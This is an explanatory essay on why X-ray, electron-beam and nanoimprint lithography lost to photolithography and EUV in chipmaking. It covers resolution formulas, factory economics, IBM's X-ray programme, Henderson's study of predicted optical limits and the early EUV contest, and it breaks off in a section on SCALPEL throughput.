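# Path dependence in chip lithography: why nanoimprint, X-ray and electron-beam methods lost to photolithography and extreme ultraviolet

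## How chips are patterned and what a production tool must do

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts a circuit's pattern on a wafer, the thin silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips. In photolithography, the standard method, a machine shines light through a master plate called a mask, or bounces light off it, onto a light-sensitive film called resist. Engineers have predicted the end of this method many times, and since the 1970s they have built several rivals to it. Proximity X-ray lithography uses X-rays to cast a mask's shadow onto the wafer. Electron-beam tools either project a mask pattern with electrons or draw the pattern directly without a mask. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned mould into liquid resist and hardens it in place. Most of these rivals could make finer lines than the light-based tools of their day, yet none has displaced photolithography in the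 mass production of advanced chips.

One newcomer, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), did reach commercial production. It prints with light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and the first electronic products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Whether the other methods lost on merit or because photolithography already had the money, suppliers and experience depends a good deal on what a factory needs from a lithography tool, which is more than the ability to print thin lines.

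### One layer of a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the factory builds each of them with much the same cycle. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the 2025 annual report of the Dutch company that alone makes EUV machines, divides the cycle into seven steps:

1. Machines deposit a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. A coating machine covers the film with resist.
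3. The lithography tool lines the wafer up with the layers already on it and exposes the resist to the mask's pattern.
4. The factory bakes the wafer and develops it. In positive resist, the more common type, the developer washes away the areas that light has struck; in negative resist it washes away the rest.
5. Reactive gases etch the film wherever no resist covers it.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions then tunes how well the bare silicon conducts.
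7. The factory strips off the remaining resist.

The cycle then repeats for each layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and going from design to mass production can take four months. The layers differ in fineness, and EUV tools print the most critical ones. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which use light of 248 or 193 nm, still print the majority.

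The tool exposes the wafer one field at a time. In current EUV tools, a field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, according to ASML, and a standard 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 such fields. The tool lights a narrow slit of the mask and moves the mask and wafer in sync until the whole pattern has been exposed, then shifts the wafer to the next field and repeats. The optics usually shrink the pattern fourfold. This makes the mask easier to manufacture, because its features are four times larger than the printed ones and any small flaw shrinks too. X-ray shadow masks and nanoimprint moulds lack this advantage because they must carry the pattern at its final size.

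### Resolution and depth of focus

Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, which limits how small a tool can print. *Optical lithography*, a history by Ronse (2006), a researcher at the Belgian institute IMEC, explains that lines repeating with a period P, measured at the scale of the wafer, split the light into separate beams. The first beam leaves at an angle α to the central one, with sin α = λ/P, where λ is the wavelength, so the finer the lines, the wider the angle. The lens has to catch at least two beams to rebuild the pattern on the wafer, so lines that are too fine leave no image.

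Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect: it is the sine of the widest angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer. The formula for resolution follows:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the width of the smallest line the tool can print reliably. The factor k1 reflects the combined quality of the mask, resist, illumination and process control. The same geometry sets its minimum. If light strikes the mask head-on, the lens must catch the central beam and the first beam beside it, so the smallest period is λ/NA. One line takes up half a period, so k1 is 0.5. If the light arrives at an angle, the central beam can pass through one edge of the lens and the adjacent beam through the opposite edge. This halves the smallest period and lowers k1 to 0.25, which ASML gives as the physical limit.

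An EUV tool with an NA of 0.33 and an assumed k1 of 0.4 has a resolution of 0.4 × 13.5 nm / 0.33, or about 16 nm. An immersion tool is a DUV machine with water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm for one such machine. With 193 nm light, that implies a k1 of 0.27, so the resolution of a single exposure can hardly improve further.

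A sharp image also has to stay sharp through the thickness of the resist and across a wafer that is never perfectly flat. The range over which it does so is the depth of focus:

DOF = k2 × λ / NA²

Here k2 is another factor that depends on the process. Kirchauer (1998), in *Some Fundamental Considerations*, put it between 0.5 and 1.0. With a k2 of 0.5, the EUV tool above has a depth of focus of 0.5 × 13.5 / 0.33², or about 62 nm. Raising the NA to 0.55, as ASML has done in its newest machines, improves the resolution by a factor of 1.7 but reduces the depth of focus to 22 nm. Depth of focus falls faster than resolution improves because the formula squares the NA. Kirchauer also combined the two formulas to show that, at equal k1 and k2, a shorter wavelength gives more depth of focus for the same line width, because the tool can reach that width with a smaller NA. This is a reason to want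 a shorter wavelength even when the old one can still barely print the line.

Chipmakers nevertheless change the wavelength last. According to Ronse, they first lower k1 with better resists and optical tricks on the existing machine, then buy a machine with a larger NA, and change the wavelength only when neither step is enough. A new wavelength usually requires new light sources, lens materials and resist chemistry, and he estimated that the change easily takes five to ten years. So even within photolithography, the established set-up has an advantage that the resolution formula leaves out.

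### What a factory asks for besides fine lines

Ronse listed three requirements for volume manufacturing: resolution, overlay and economics. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer below. A contact that misses its wire is useless, however finely it is printed. The old rule of thumb allowed an overlay error of about a third of the smallest feature, but memory chips now tolerate less error. Paul van Gerven, in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, gave an overlay figure of 0.9 nm, the width of a few atoms, for ASML's current 0.33 NA tool.

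Throughput is the number of wafers the tool processes per hour. The same machine handles more than 220 at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre, which leaves about 16 seconds for each wafer and a fifth of a second for each field. A resist that needs a larger dose slows the tool down, so a throughput figure given without a dose is a poor guide to what a factory will get. Raising throughput also makes overlay harder to control, since a faster stage is harder to place exactly. ASML has nevertheless improved both on its immersion machines. Raaijmakers (2021) reported that overlay error fell from 3 nm to 1 nm over about a decade while throughput rose from 175 to 295 wafers an hour. Any rival therefore had to match a technology that was improving in both respects.

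Buyers pay more for faster tools. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML told investors that the price of its EUV tool rose in proportion to its output when that went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour.

Uptime is the share of time a tool is available for work. ASML's 0.55 NA machines had 84% uptime in September 2026 and were expected to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), a Chinese news report of a company talk.

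Defectivity is the number of printing faults per unit area of wafer. A random speck spoils a chip or two. A flaw on the mask is worse, because the tool copies it onto every wafer until someone notices. In the 1970s many factories pressed the mask directly against the resist. Ronse recalled that the main trouble with this was resist sticking to the mask, which caused the same faults on wafer after wafer until somebody cleaned the mask.

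All of these affect the cost per layer, which is what the factory spends on tool time, masks and resist to pattern one layer, including any repeat exposures. The cost per good chip is the cost of the whole finished wafer divided by the number of chips that work.

A hypothetical example shows how a tool that prints finer lines can lose to an established one. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers, and all other processing costs $6,000 per wafer. The established tool costs $80 million and the finer tool $50 million. Each lasts five years and costs another $4 million a year to run. Finer lines shrink the chip from 1 cm² to 0.8 cm², so more chips fit on a wafer. If fatal defects are randomly distributed, the fraction of chips that work is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre across all layers.

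| | Established tool | Finer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of one tool | $20 million | $14 million |
| Throughput (wafers per hour) | 250 | 20 |
| Uptime | 90% | 70% |
| Tool cost per exposure | $10 | $114 |
| Mask and resist per exposure | $20 | $60 |
| Cost per layer | $30 | $174 |
| Cost of finished wafer | $6,300 | $7,740 |
| Chips per wafer | 600 | 750 |
| Fatal faults per cm² | 0.1 | 0.5 |
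| Good chips per wafer | 543 | 503 |
| Cost per good chip | $11.60 | $15.40 |

In this example, the finer tool is cheaper to buy and fits a quarter more chips on the wafer, but each good chip still costs a third more. Faults add more to that cost than slowness does. If the finer tool matched its rival's throughput, a chip would still cost $13.30. If it stayed slow but its faults fell to 0.1 per square centimetre, a chip would cost $11.20, slightly less than with the established tool. A fault wastes all the other work done on that chip, and that work accounts for most of the chip's cost. Slowness mainly raises the investment a factory needs. A factory that starts 40,000 wafers a month would need three of the established tools, at a total of $240 million, or forty of the finer ones, at $2 billion, plus a building large enough to hold them.

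Chipmakers are now making this kind of calculation about the 0.55 NA EUV tools. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Intel had become the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with them. By September, ten of the machines were running at four customers. There is now little doubt that they can print finer patterns, and *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) judged that adoption depends mainly on whether buyers can justify the added cost. The alternative is to build one dense layer from several exposures on a 0.33 NA tool. DIGITIMES's *High NA EUV商轉進程仍取決於商業成本考量 Low NA多重曝光短期內仍是主流選擇* (2026), a Taiwanese research note, expects this to remain the mainstream choice in the short term.

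### Masks and resists come from other firms

To print chips, a lithography tool must be combined with other products, chiefly masks and resists, which economists call its complements. Other companies make most of them. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, lists the suppliers for EUV. The Japanese firms AGC and Hoya make the blank mask plates. IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare and JEOL in Japan supply the machines that write patterns on the plates, and KLA and Lasertec supply the machines that inspect them. JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the makers of resist.

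An advance in a complementary technology can make an inadequate tool usable. Early 248 nm light sources had about a tenth of the power of the lamps they were to replace, which would have ruined throughput. Chemists compensated by developing resists in which light releases an acid, and each acid molecule then alters thousands of sites in the film during baking. It took a few years of research to make these resists reliable, after which a weak source was enough.

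Inadequate supporting technology can also hold back a good idea. Ronse described a type of mask that shifts the phase of light in alternate openings and can greatly sharpen the image. Chipmakers had little wish to use it in production because its flaws were hard to detect and repair, and mask makers could not guarantee a mask without defects. A wholly new kind of lithography faces this problem with all its supporting technologies. Chipmakers will not buy the tool until suppliers invest in resists and masks for it, which suppliers have little reason to do before the tool sells.

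### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The usual cause is increasing returns, where each sale of the established tool helps pay for the next improvement and draws in more suppliers, so the tool becomes more attractive as more factories own it. Lock-in occurs when switching to a rival costs too much, even if the rival could have been as good or better. It is hard to establish that the rival could have been as good, because an incumbent may be cheaper by nature or because of decades of investment, and its price looks the same either way. Evidence against lock-in would include a rival that hit a physical limit no plausible budget could have lifted, a rival that failed despite ample money and time, or chipmakers with little invested in the old tools who examined the rival and rejected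 it. If the industry did switch, at great expense, once something better was ready, any lock-in cannot have been very strong.

EUV bears on that last point, and it is hard to classify. It is a form of photolithography because it uses light, a mask, optics that shrink the pattern, and resist, and it obeys the same resolution formula. But in the 1990s it was also one of the untried alternatives. It was first called "soft X-ray projection lithography", and VerWey recounts that when Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented first results in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe them. In 1993 its researchers renamed it "extreme ultraviolet", partly to avoid the association with X-ray lithography and to benefit from deep ultraviolet's good reputation. If EUV counts as photolithography, then one method has dominated throughout, but if it counts as an alternative, then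 an outsider took over the most demanding layers. Ronse, writing in 2006, called it a natural extension of optical lithography but also very different from it, because air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses and a reflective mask.

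## X-rays and electron beams against improving optics, 1970–1993

EUV's researchers did not want to be associated with X-ray lithography, which was about twenty years old by 1993. X-ray lithography and electron-beam writing both owed much of their support to a belief that light could not print features much smaller than a micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre). Schattenburg (2007), in *History of the “Three Beams” Conference, the Birth of the Information Age*, traced the spread of this belief to a paper that Thornley and Hatzakis of IBM gave in 1967. They had used an electron beam to make metal lines 1 µm wide, aligned with an earlier layer to within 0.2 µm. They wrote that optical methods were usually thought to hit a "light barrier" at 1 to 3 µm, and that electrons were the only known way past it. Within a few years almost every chipmaker except Intel had started a large electron-beam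 programme.

Schattenburg, who works on beam technology at MIT, called the barrier a fiction that people accepted because IBM was so large and rich. He pointed out that optical microscopes could already show detail well below 1 µm in the nineteenth century. But a microscope does this over a tiny field, while a factory has to print whole chips, layer after layer, at an affordable price. In *X-Ray Lithography In Japan* (1991), a report by a panel of US experts, Clemens, Hill and colleagues recalled that engineers in 1970 knew what microscopes could do but doubted that anyone could manufacture parts with features smaller than about ten wavelengths of the light. Their guess about production was wrong, since by 1991 factories were printing features less than two wavelengths wide with the same ultraviolet light.

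### How proximity X-ray lithography works

Spears and Smith published the first X-ray lithography results in 1972, using an arrangement already familiar from ultraviolet light. Some factories held the mask about 10 µm above the wafer to keep it from touching the resist, then shone light through it to cast a shadow of the same size. Light spreads as it crosses the gap, blurring the shadow's edges by roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap. The blur is about 2 µm with 400 nm light and a 10 µm gap, but only 0.14 µm with 1 nm X-rays and a 20 µm gap.

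The first difficulty with X-ray lithography was finding a source. In an X-ray tube, electrons strike a metal target, which gives off X-rays in all directions. Herriott's *The Development of Device Lithography* (1983) identified the method's major problem as the lack of a reliable bright source and a sensitive enough resist, which made exposures too long. A plasma source, which focuses a powerful pulsed laser on a metal target, could fit into a machine of ordinary size. However, *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* (Physics Today, October 1991) put the output of existing plasma sources at least ten times below what a factory needed.

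That left the synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light. The electrons give off intense X-rays as they turn, and pipes carry these to exposure stations around the ring. The beam arrives as a wide, flat ribbon, so at many stations a tilting mirror sweeps it up and down across the mask. Where the mask has no absorbing metal, the X-rays pass through and expose the resist below. The machine then moves the wafer to the next position, aligns it and repeats the exposure.

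X-ray lithography had advantages besides printing fine lines. According to Clemens and colleagues, an exposure error of 5 to 8% could change the width of an optically printed line by 10% or more, while an error of as much as 50% in an X-ray exposure would change the width by less than 10%. X-rays also pass through small specks of light material, so some of the dust that ruins an optical exposure does not affect an X-ray exposure.

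### Why a same-size mask is hard to make

An optical mask is a thick glass plate, which would absorb these X-rays, so an X-ray mask has to be a membrane, typically a film of silicon nitride or silicon 1 to a few micrometres thick, stretched across a rigid frame. The pattern on it has to be made of a heavy metal, such as gold, tantalum or tungsten, that is thick enough to stop the X-rays. In Japan the metal was usually about 0.8 µm thick, so for a chip with 0.25 µm features the mask maker had to cut metal walls more than three times as tall as they were wide.

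X-ray lithography had no lens to shrink the pattern, so every error on the mask reached the wafer at full size. Clemens and colleagues put the tolerance for a 0.25 µm feature at 10%, or 25 nm. If mask errors used up all of this tolerance, an optical mask five times larger than the printed pattern could be off by 125 nm, but an X-ray mask by only 25 nm. Electron-beam machines wrote both kinds of mask, so X-ray lithography needed far more accurate machines than optical lithography did.

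The membrane then had to hold its shape. Any stress in the metal pulls the thin film sideways and shifts the pattern, and X-rays could alter the stress in some films. Herriott wrote that X-ray masks were becoming less distorted, but that tolerances were also tightening because optical tools kept improving. Researchers were turning to smaller masks that covered only part of the wafer at a time, which reduced the distortion but made the machine more complicated and expensive. The shadow cast by an X-ray mask is also difficult to adjust. An optical machine can change its magnification slightly to fit a wafer that has warped during earlier steps. Clemens and colleagues expected X-ray users to need either a new way to adjust the pattern or wafers that warped less.

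The panel visited twenty Japanese companies and laboratories in 1990 and found general agreement that the mask materials were good enough. The main worry was the accuracy of the pattern. Aligning the mask and wafer was another problem. Chips with 0.25 µm features needed a total error below 0.05 µm, but the best result the panel heard of was 0.1 µm. The panel was surprised that nobody in Japan was working on ways to inspect and repair the masks. Its hosts expected to buy that equipment when they needed it, and some expected to buy it from the United States.

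### IBM's programme

IBM went further with X-rays than any other American company. It began work at the Brookhaven synchrotron in New York state in the early 1980s. Acosta, Rippstein and colleagues (1989) reported high-performance circuits with 0.5 µm features, made at Brookhaven with X-ray lithography at every level. Two years later, commercial optical tools were printing lines narrower than 0.8 µm, so IBM's lead in line width was modest.

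IBM then built its own facility at East Fishkill, New York, for about $100 million. The ring, called Helios, came from Oxford Instruments in Britain. Tech Monitor reported that it cost about $25 million and could supply some 16 exposure machines. IBM expected to use it for making memory chips from about 1998.

*IBM advanced lithography facility* (Lesoine and Leavey, 1998) is the operators' own account of the first five years. The synchrotron was the most reliable machine in the building, available about 99% of the time, although many people had doubted that ordinary technicians could run it. But the first exposure machines handled at most 4 wafers an hour, while an optical tool could handle 30 to 50. In a test in November 1997, a newer machine made 3,286 wafer passes in 12 days of continuous running, or about 11 an hour.

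The narrow gap between mask and wafer also caused trouble. IBM worked with a gap of 20 µm and would have needed 15 µm for 100 nm lines and 10 µm for 70 nm lines. Some wafers arrived with lumps as much as 30 µm high buried under earlier layers, which could damage the mask. The staff developed a laser tool to burn the lumps off, sacrificing a few chips on the wafer. The printing itself worked, and about 99% of bits in memory test arrays were functional, comparable to the share on wafers exposed optically alongside them.

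Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, put IBM's total investment in X-ray lithography at over a billion dollars. She gave no breakdown, and the East Fishkill facility would account for no more than a tenth of it. If the total was anywhere near that size, it is hard to argue that the method failed because IBM spent too little on it.

A factory that wanted to follow IBM into X-ray lithography would have had to commit all at once. Clemens and colleagues estimated that a complete X-ray system would cost nearly $100 million, plus at least as much again for buildings and other equipment, and they called the decision virtually irreversible. A chipmaker could buy a single optical machine for $2 million and remove it if it performed poorly. If the ring that supplied the X-rays failed, most of the factory would have stopped, and a spare ring was too expensive. The cost per machine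 was less of an obstacle. One panel member calculated that a ring serving 24 stations would add about $1 million to the cost of each, less than the cost of the projection optics in a competing DUV machine. X-rays might therefore have been competitive on price for a very large memory factory that ran all its stations.

In July 1998 Lesoine and Leavey still called X-ray lithography the most likely successor to optics, but IBM never took it into volume production. In a later conference talk reported by SemiWiki, William Siegle, a veteran of the field, called X-rays the industry's big blind alley. He blamed the synchrotron, the same-size membrane mask and, above all, the false assumption that optics would not get past 0.25 µm. How much the method's own weaknesses contributed to its failure is still disputed. A few start-ups have recently taken up X-rays again.

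### Drawing with a single electron beam

Direct write uses no mask. Instead, a computer steers a small, focused spot of electrons over the resist and switches it on and off. The resolution was never in doubt, since by 1961 Möllenstedt and Speidel at the University of Tübingen had drawn lines 14 nm wide, slightly finer than the 16 nm calculated above for an EUV tool.

The trouble is speed. A resist needs a certain dose, which for electrons is the electric charge per unit area, and the beam's current sets how fast the charge arrives:

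writing time = dose × area / current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Exposing the whole surface at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre requires about 21 millicoulombs, which a 1-microampere beam takes nearly six hours to deliver. A current EUV tool exposes about 1,300 wafers in that time. If the pattern fills only a third of the surface, the beam needs about two hours.

Wafers were smaller in the 1980s, but so were beam currents. In 1981, Eidson, Haase and Scudder of Hewlett-Packard described a machine they had designed to deliver up to 600 nanoamperes in a 0.5 µm spot. At that current, a 100 mm wafer coated with PMMA, the standard high-resolution resist, would have taken 3.6 hours to expose, because PMMA needed about 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. PBS needed only 1 microcoulomb per square centimetre, which would have allowed about 27 wafers an hour, not counting the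 time to load, move and align them. But PBS stood up poorly to etching, so it was better suited to making masks than wafers.

Raising the current does not solve the problem, because electrons repel one another and a stronger beam blurs. The machine also has to place its spot about 126 billion times to cover a 100 mm wafer in 0.25 µm squares. Herriott put the speed of most machines at 40 to 500 million positions a second, so a wafer would take between 4 and 52 minutes. Halving the width of the squares quadruples the time. An optical tool exposes every point under its light at once, so a finer pattern takes no longer.

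The makers of these machines regularly overestimated how fast they would run. The consultancy VLSI Research calculated in 1980 that direct write would need about 20 wafers an hour to be economical, according to Chip History Center's *Historical Perspectives* (1999). Hewlett-Packard promised 30 and achieved 1 to 3, IBM promised 10 to 20 and achieved 1 or 2, and the toolmaker ETEC promised 20 and eventually specified 1. Herriott gave a higher figure of about 6 for the best systems. The machines cost $1 million to $4 million each. An advanced optical tool cost about $1 million, and the fastest new one could expose 100 wafers an hour.

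Direct write, which needs no masks, made sense for very small orders. Clemens and colleagues estimated that a set of ten optical masks cost about $20,000, or 2 cents a chip for a run of a million but $200 a chip for a run of a hundred. IBM and others therefore used electron beams for prototypes and special circuits. Electron beams had their largest success in mask making, where a slow machine is acceptable because one mask prints many wafers. By 1980 they were the standard tool for making masks, so their fine resolution was mostly used to improve photolithography.

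Photolithography's incumbency explains the failure of single-beam electron direct write less well than that of X-ray lithography. Electrons in a beam repel each other, and wider adoption would not have changed that. Machines with many beams might avoid this limitation, but Herriott thought in 1983 that practical problems made them improbable.

### Henderson's study of a limit that kept moving

Henderson, then at MIT, wrote a paper on why so many experts expected optical lithography to fail. Management writers had described a technology "life cycle" in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows near a natural limit. Some thought engineers could predict that limit from physics. Henderson tested this idea by studying the makers of optical lithography machines.

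She collected research costs and sales revenue for every product-development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she interviewed more than a hundred people, including, as far as possible, the senior design engineer of each project and a senior marketing executive from each firm. Most interviews lasted about two hours. She then wrote histories of the firms and the technology and sent them to people who knew the events for correction.

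The results looked just like a life cycle when plotted against time or research effort, with quick early gains and later ones that took more time and work. But predictions of the limit had repeatedly been wrong. In the late 1970s experts took the numerical aperture (NA) to be at most about 0.167 and k1 to be about 1. For the 436 nm light then in use, the resolution formula gives 436 nm / 0.167, or 2.6 µm. They thought light much below 240 nm would be difficult to use, which put the final limit at 1.44 µm.

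Part of the case for 0.167 came from the chipmakers. They wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the resolution, to allow for uneven wafers. With k2 at 0.5, this means:

0.5 × λ / NA² = 3 × 1 × λ / NA, so NA = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167

Because the wavelength cancels out, a larger lens was useless with any colour of light as long as users insisted on the ratio of three. A shorter wavelength seemed to be the only way forward, and X-rays and electrons had the shortest available.

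Each of the assumptions failed within about a decade. The leading machines of the 1970s formed their image with mirrors, a design that could hardly go beyond an NA of 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which appeared in 1978, could exceed that limit. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens making, which experts had regarded as a mature craft. Western firms took years to match them. Chipmakers meanwhile learned to keep wafers in focus well enough to accept a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which raises the permitted NA in the formula above to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control brought k1 down to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

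Putting these values into the resolution formula shows how much each change was worth:

| Assumptions | 436 nm light | 365 nm light | 240 nm light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NA 0.167, k1 1.0 (late 1970s) | 2.6 µm | 2.2 µm | 1.44 µm |
| NA 0.5, k1 1.0 | 0.87 µm | 0.73 µm | 0.48 µm |
| NA 0.5, k1 0.8 | 0.70 µm | 0.58 µm | 0.38 µm |
| NA 0.5, k1 0.5 | 0.44 µm | 0.37 µm | 0.24 µm |

The table includes 365 nm because Henderson mistakenly gives 240 nm as the wavelength of the "i-line", a bright line in the spectrum of mercury lamps. The i-line is at 365 nm, so her limit of 1.44 µm applies to deep ultraviolet light, and some of her later figures for the i-line are too optimistic. Her main argument still holds, because even with the old 436 nm light, better lenses, resists and factory practice could lower the limit from 2.6 µm to less than half a micrometre.

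### Whether the belief steered the money

Henderson also argued that engineers had worked with the same kind of machine for so long that they mistook its current performance for an absolute limit. In her view, this belief could become self-fulfilling, because firms invest according to what they think is possible, and lenses would stop improving if everyone stopped working on them.

Her evidence that the limit rested on temporary conditions is very good, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see which number changed. Her evidence on investment is weaker. She did not compare firms that believed in the limit with firms that doubted it, and wrote only that the belief "appears" to have played an important role. Her interviewees described the views of the late 1970s after events had disproved them, although trade articles from the time show the same confidence that optics would soon be replaced.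 Her project data cover the makers of optical machines, so they cannot show how far X-ray lithography would have advanced with the same customers and years of use.

The prediction was not self-fulfilling. It drew investment to X-rays and electron beams, but optics still won. This is evidence against any simple account in which the method with the most confident backers wins.

Chipmakers used optical tools in production every day, and so learned to control focus and lower k1. No X-ray user had a comparable chance to learn. Sales of optical tools also paid for further research. Clemens and colleagues estimated that at least $200 million a year was going into optical lithography in Japan, assuming that toolmakers reinvested a tenth of their sales. SORTEC, the Japanese X-ray consortium, had $100 million for ten years, though its members also ran their own programmes. Physics Today attributed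 some of the progress in optics to manufacturers' wish to protect their existing investments. The Japanese companies told the panel much the same, but they also mentioned technical barriers and the long record of improvement in optics. They had prepared for X-rays and would switch if they had to.

They never had to, because the forecasts went on failing:

| Date | Source of the forecast | Expected limit of optics |
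|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Thornley and Hatzakis of IBM | 1–3 µm |
| Late 1970s | Experts cited by Henderson | 1.44 µm |
| 1983 | Chipmakers at a conference, according to the Chip History Center | 0.5 µm |
| 1991 | Researchers cited by Clemens and colleagues | 0.25 µm |
| 1994 | Experts cited by Henderson | 0.2 µm |

Today's immersion tools print lines of 0.038 µm in a single exposure. Even after reviewing dozens of defeated challengers to optical lithography, Schattenburg made the opposite mistake in 2007 and underestimated one. He judged that the prognosis for EUV was not good, but products with EUV-made chips were on sale by 2019.

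## The contest to replace deep ultraviolet light, 1994–2005

EUV had met skepticism long before Schattenburg dismissed it. In 1986, the year Kinoshita's audience in Japan doubted his results, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government to support similar work, using soft X-ray lasers with mirrors made of many thin layers. VerWey recounts that the official review was "extremely negative". The reviewers wrote that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 µm. They underestimated how small chipmakers would want to go, a different mistake from that of believers in the "light barrier", who had underestimated what optics could print.

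In 1988, members of the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, proposed a complete system for printing chips with soft X-rays. By the early 1990s, Bell Labs and Sandia, another government laboratory, had demonstrated one that used light from a laser-heated plasma. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for the research in 1992, and the following year the researchers replaced the name "soft X-ray" with "extreme ultraviolet" (EUV). In 1994 the Department of Energy began funding a national EUV programme at three of its laboratories and Bell Labs. Budget cuts soon ended that support, and Intel paid to keep the researchers together.

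### A deadline without a method

Chipmakers expected to need a successor to DUV by about 2005. The date came from the industry roadmap, in which chipmakers, suppliers and research groups set out when each new line width should reach production. By late 1997 it scheduled chips with 100 nm features for 2004 and 70 nm features for 2007.

A shared timetable lets a resist maker start work on a new chemistry before the tool sells, trusting that the tool and the masks will be ready in the same year. But Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998) reported that development tools were needed five to six years before production, so the first 100 nm tools had to exist by 1998 or 1999. Resist makers took seven to ten years to recover their research costs, and they were still spending on resists for 193 nm light.

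The roadmap gave suppliers a date but no method. Wiley (1999), who worked at the mask inspection equipment maker KLA-Tencor, wrote in *What Shall We Work On Now?* that if he ran research at a mask company, he would not know what to work on. Each of the four leading methods needed its own type of mask, with different inspection, processing and handling. Developing equipment for all four would be slow and expensive, but it was also the safest course for a supplier. For each method, Wiley judged the mask to be a harder problem than the source, optics, resist or alignment.

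Agreeing on a favourite was therefore useful even if nobody could be sure it was the best method. SEMATECH, a research consortium that the US government and American chipmakers had founded in 1987, tried to reach agreement by gathering supporters of the rival methods and asking them to vote.

### The candidates

| Method | Main backers | Mask | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity X-ray | IBM, Mitsubishi, Canon | Same-size membrane | Mask accuracy, narrow gap |
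| EUV | Intel and partners | Mirror with a pattern four times larger | Light source, mask defects |
| Electron projection | Lucent (SCALPEL); IBM and Nikon (PREVAIL) | Thin membrane | Beam current, joining of stripes |
| Ion projection | Siemens | Stencil with real holes | Double masks, beam current |
| Direct write with many electron columns | No single main backer | None | Speed |

Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000), a trade report written after a tour of the American laboratories, describes mirrors coated with 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair half a wavelength thick. Every pair reflects a little light, and the thickness keeps the reflections in step so that they add up. The best mirrors reflected about 70% of the light. In the American prototype, the light bounced off seven of them,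 including the mask, so only 0.7⁷, or 8%, got through. Small gains in reflectance therefore mattered a good deal, as did a brighter source.

Ion projection used charged atoms instead of electrons. Ions cannot cross even a thin membrane, so the mask had to be a stencil with holes cut through it. The centre of a ring-shaped opening would fall out of such a stencil, so printing a ring required two complementary masks, each used in a separate exposure to print part of the shape.

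### How SCALPEL makes an image, and why it is slow

Bell Labs invented SCALPEL (scattering with angular limitation projection electron-beam lithography) in 1989. A broad beam of electrons, at about 100,000 electronvolts, strikes a mask made of a thin membrane of light atoms, patterned with a thin layer of a heavy metal such as tungsten. Electrons pass through both materials, but the heavy atoms deflect them more sharply. A magnetic lens then brings the electrons to a plate with a small hole in it. Electrons that crossed only the membrane have hardly changed direction, so they go through the hole and expose the resist. Most of those that crossed the metal hit the plate instead, so the corresponding part of the resist stays unexposed. The plate therefore absorbs most of the energy that would heat and distort an ordinary stencil or absorbing mask, which has to stop the electrons itself.

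The electron lenses could image only a small part of a chip sharply, so the machine printed the pattern in stripes and joined them on the wafer. Harriott (1998) of Bell Labs reported in *SCALPEL* that his group's test machine joined stripes across a field 1 cm square with errors below 50 nm. An old rule allows errors of up to a third of the smallest feature, or 43 nm for a 130 nm chip. Harriott expected calibration and better masks to reduce the errors to 10 nm, which the group had already achieved with the stage at rest. IBM's PREVAIL used a similar principle but shifted the axis of the electron lenses to follow the beam, which let it cover a wider field.

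Joining stripes looked solvable, but the repulsion between electrons was harder to overcome, for the same reason that it had limited single-beam direct write. Part of the repulsion is a smooth outward push that acts like a weak lens, and operators can cancel most of it by refocusing. But the electrons are also spaced randomly within the beam, so near neighbours push each other sideways by unpredictable amounts. *Global Space Charge Effect in SCALPEL* (2000), a Bell Labs paper, explains that no lens can correct the resulting blur.

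Bell Labs measured how fast this blur grows. *Space-Charge Effects in Projection Electron-Beam Lithography* reports experiments on the SCALPEL test machine in which blur rose with the beam current to the power 1.029, with an uncertainty of 0.16. In other words, doubling the current roughly doubled the blur. If blur = c × current, where c depends on the design of the machine, the formula for writing time from the previous section becomes:

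writing time = c × dose × area / blur

A sharper image takes longer to print because reducing the blur means reducing the beam current. Suppose a resist needs 10 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern fills half of a 300 mm wafer. The beam has to deliver about 3,500 microcoulombs. At 30 microamperes this takes two minutes, so the machine can expose at most 30 wafers an hour, even without counting time for loading and alignment. To match the 80 wafers an hour of the DUV tools of 2000, the current would have to rise to nearly 80 microamperes, which would produce 2.6 times as much blur. If chipmakers instead wanted to halve the line width and the blur, the current would have to fall to 15 microamperes, and output would fall to 15 wafers an hour.

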